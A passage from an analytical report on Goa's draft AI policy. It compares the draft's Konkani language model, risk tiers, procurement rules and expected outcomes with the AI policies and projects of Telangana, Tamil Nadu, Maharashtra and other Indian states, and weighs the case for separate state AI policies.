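Several of the other projects are official, so the claim does not hold even if it is limited to projects in state policies. Telangana's 2024 strategy, *AI-Powered Telangana*, has a chapter on local datasets and models. Maharashtra's policy provides for datasets in Marathi and tribal languages and a centre of excellence for Marathi. Maharashtra approved its policy five days before Goa's draft went online, so Goa's drafters had little time to take it into account, but Telangana's strategy was more than a year old.

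The comparison with Tamil Nadu gives Goa's claim some support. In May 2026 the state was still "exploring" Tamil models, according to *Excl: Tamil Nadu steps up AI ambitions with Tamil-language model plans* (Shivakumar, 2026). The draft's entry for a Tamil model therefore seems to describe a plan, whereas BHASHINI launched a Konkani model in October. Tamil also has many more speakers than Konkani, so companies have more reason to support it without state help.

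Elsewhere in the table, the department claimed more narrowly that Goa is the only state with a mandate for a Konkani model. This is probably true, but it isn't much of a distinction, because Konkani is Goa's official language and no other state has the same reason to build one. The department could more usefully point out that one of Goa's five schemes is for language AI.

### Do the risk tiers set Goa apart?

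The draft also lists its risk tiers among Goa's distinguishing features. The table mentions no tiers for the other four states, which supports the claim, but it is only a short summary by the department that makes the claim. Press reports are not much help either, because they usually focus on money and jobs.

Goa was not the first state to write rules for government AI. Tamil Nadu's 2020 policy introduced a scorecard called DEEP-MAX for evaluating AI systems, including their protection against misuse. The Kerala High Court's rules of July 2025 limit AI to an assisting role in district courts and guard against AI-generated content influencing judges' reasoning. Odisha's policy includes measures for privacy, fairness and transparency, Ommcom News reported. Maharashtra's minister said his state would be the first with a dedicated framework for ethical AI, although Tamil Nadu had introduced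 its policy six years earlier.

Goa's tiers classify systems by purpose, while Tamil Nadu's scorecard would rate the software itself. Goa could use its tiers to decide which systems need an impact assessment and a scorecard to make the assessments comparable.

Odisha gives departments more freedom. Argus News reported that they have administrative authority to acquire AI tools for their own needs. This should make purchases faster, but a department may have nobody who can check a supplier's claims. Goa's plan to put standard conditions into every tender is safer and need not cause much delay in a state with relatively few departments.

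The draft's requirements for approval before use and yearly outside audits afterward are more distinctive than its tiers. If the approved policy dropped these requirements, the tiers would have little practical effect.

### What earlier policies have delivered

Telangana's September 2024 strategy has the clearest targets. The state planned to improve services for more than 10 million people and raise government employees' productivity by over 20 per cent within three years, according to NewsDrum's *Telangana aims to improve delivery of services to over 1 crore citizens*. It also aimed to train 500,000 people by 2027.

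About halfway through that period, Goa's draft listed the results as a launched programme, newly appointed departmental officers and continuing work on datasets, with no figures for people trained or productivity. Tamil Nadu's entry is similar, listing an ethics policy in force and a framework for its mission. Goa's drafters were using these states as models and had good reason to look for stronger results, so the lack of figures is a reason for caution.

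The draft's more concrete results come from individual projects:

| State | Project | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan | Health data platform | More than 46 million people reached; 6 million at high risk identified |
| Andhra Pradesh | Classroom devices for daily tests | In use across about 8,000 government high schools |
| Gujarat | Police control room with smart cameras | Help in about 220 serious cases |
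| Uttar Pradesh | Traffic management | In use in ten cities, with a reported fall in road accidents |

Even these figures mostly measure activity rather than results. Rajasthan's platform could identify 6 million people at high risk without improving their health, and accidents in Uttar Pradesh might have fallen for other reasons. But the projects did reach the public, and some did not depend on a general AI policy. Andhra Pradesh, Gujarat and Uttar Pradesh are not on the Centre for Society and Policy's list of states with a dedicated AI policy or mission. This suggests that Goa should choose one or two useful systems, such as those for flood warnings or medicine stocks, and measure their effects before starting dozens of others.

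An AI policy also has a limited effect on where companies settle. The Centre for Society and Policy noted that Karnataka has no single AI policy, yet the state has 36 per cent of India's AI firms and 51 per cent of their funding. Andhra Pradesh had a policy for AI cloud centres by 2018 but is not among the ten states with the most AI firms. Bengaluru's long history in software probably explains much more of Karnataka's lead than any recent policy.

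Goa has fewer than ten AI firms in the company database that the Centre used, although The Navhind Times reported about 25 in 2025. The database counts only "native AI" firms, which may explain the difference. India has about 2,100 such firms, or 1.7 per million residents, and Goa would need only three to exceed that average. But its target of attracting five global AI companies by 2028 is ambitious for such a small base.

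### Should every state have its own policy?

Supporters of state AI policies argue that states can try different approaches and copy what works. South First's *Telangana's lessons for India's AI journey* (2026) describes states as potential "laboratories of innovation" that can design programmes for local conditions. States run most public hospitals, schools and police forces, so they have to decide how to use AI in them whatever the national government does. A ministry in New Delhi is also unlikely to give much attention to Konkani or to fishing in Goa.

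Goa's draft shows that states do copy from one another. The department took some ideas from much larger states and rejected others, such as face recognition for school attendance. But states can learn from one another only if they publish their failures and costs as well as their launches. Goa could set an example by publishing what each scheme spent and how many people still used its services a year later.

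Separate state AI policies may increase inequality between states, which is one argument against them. The Centre for Society and Policy found that active AI policies are concentrated in the south and west, where most AI firms already are. It warned that AI could become a source of regional inequality "sharper than earlier IT-led growth". Goa, with one of India's highest incomes per head, can spend ₹571 per resident per year, while the much poorer Chhattisgarh plans to spend ₹39. Separate state budgets will tend to widen this gap, though national funding could narrow it.

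States may also waste money competing for the same companies. Maharashtra offers capital subsidies of up to 20 per cent, a full exemption from stamp duty (a tax on property deeds and other documents) and cheaper electricity. Goa's draft offered seven years of tax refunds. If a company moved from Pune to Panaji for the refund, Goa would gain jobs but India would gain almost nothing, and the public would pay for the move. Goa is also unlikely to outbid Maharashtra, whose venture fund alone is twice the size of Goa's whole AI outlay.

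Different rules can add costs too. A company selling the same X-ray software to several states might need an impact assessment in Goa, a scorecard in Tamil Nadu and something else under Maharashtra's planned framework. Large suppliers could manage this, but a startup might sell in only one state. The states could agree on a common technical file for each product and still test the product on their own patients.

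Cooperation between states makes most sense for language data and computing power, where each state would otherwise pay for much the same thing. Goa already plans to use BHASHINI and the national GPU programme, and to release its Konkani model for anyone to use, which would benefit Konkani speakers in Maharashtra and Karnataka. In return, Goa could use Maharashtra's Marathi datasets, since Goa's official language law also allows Marathi.
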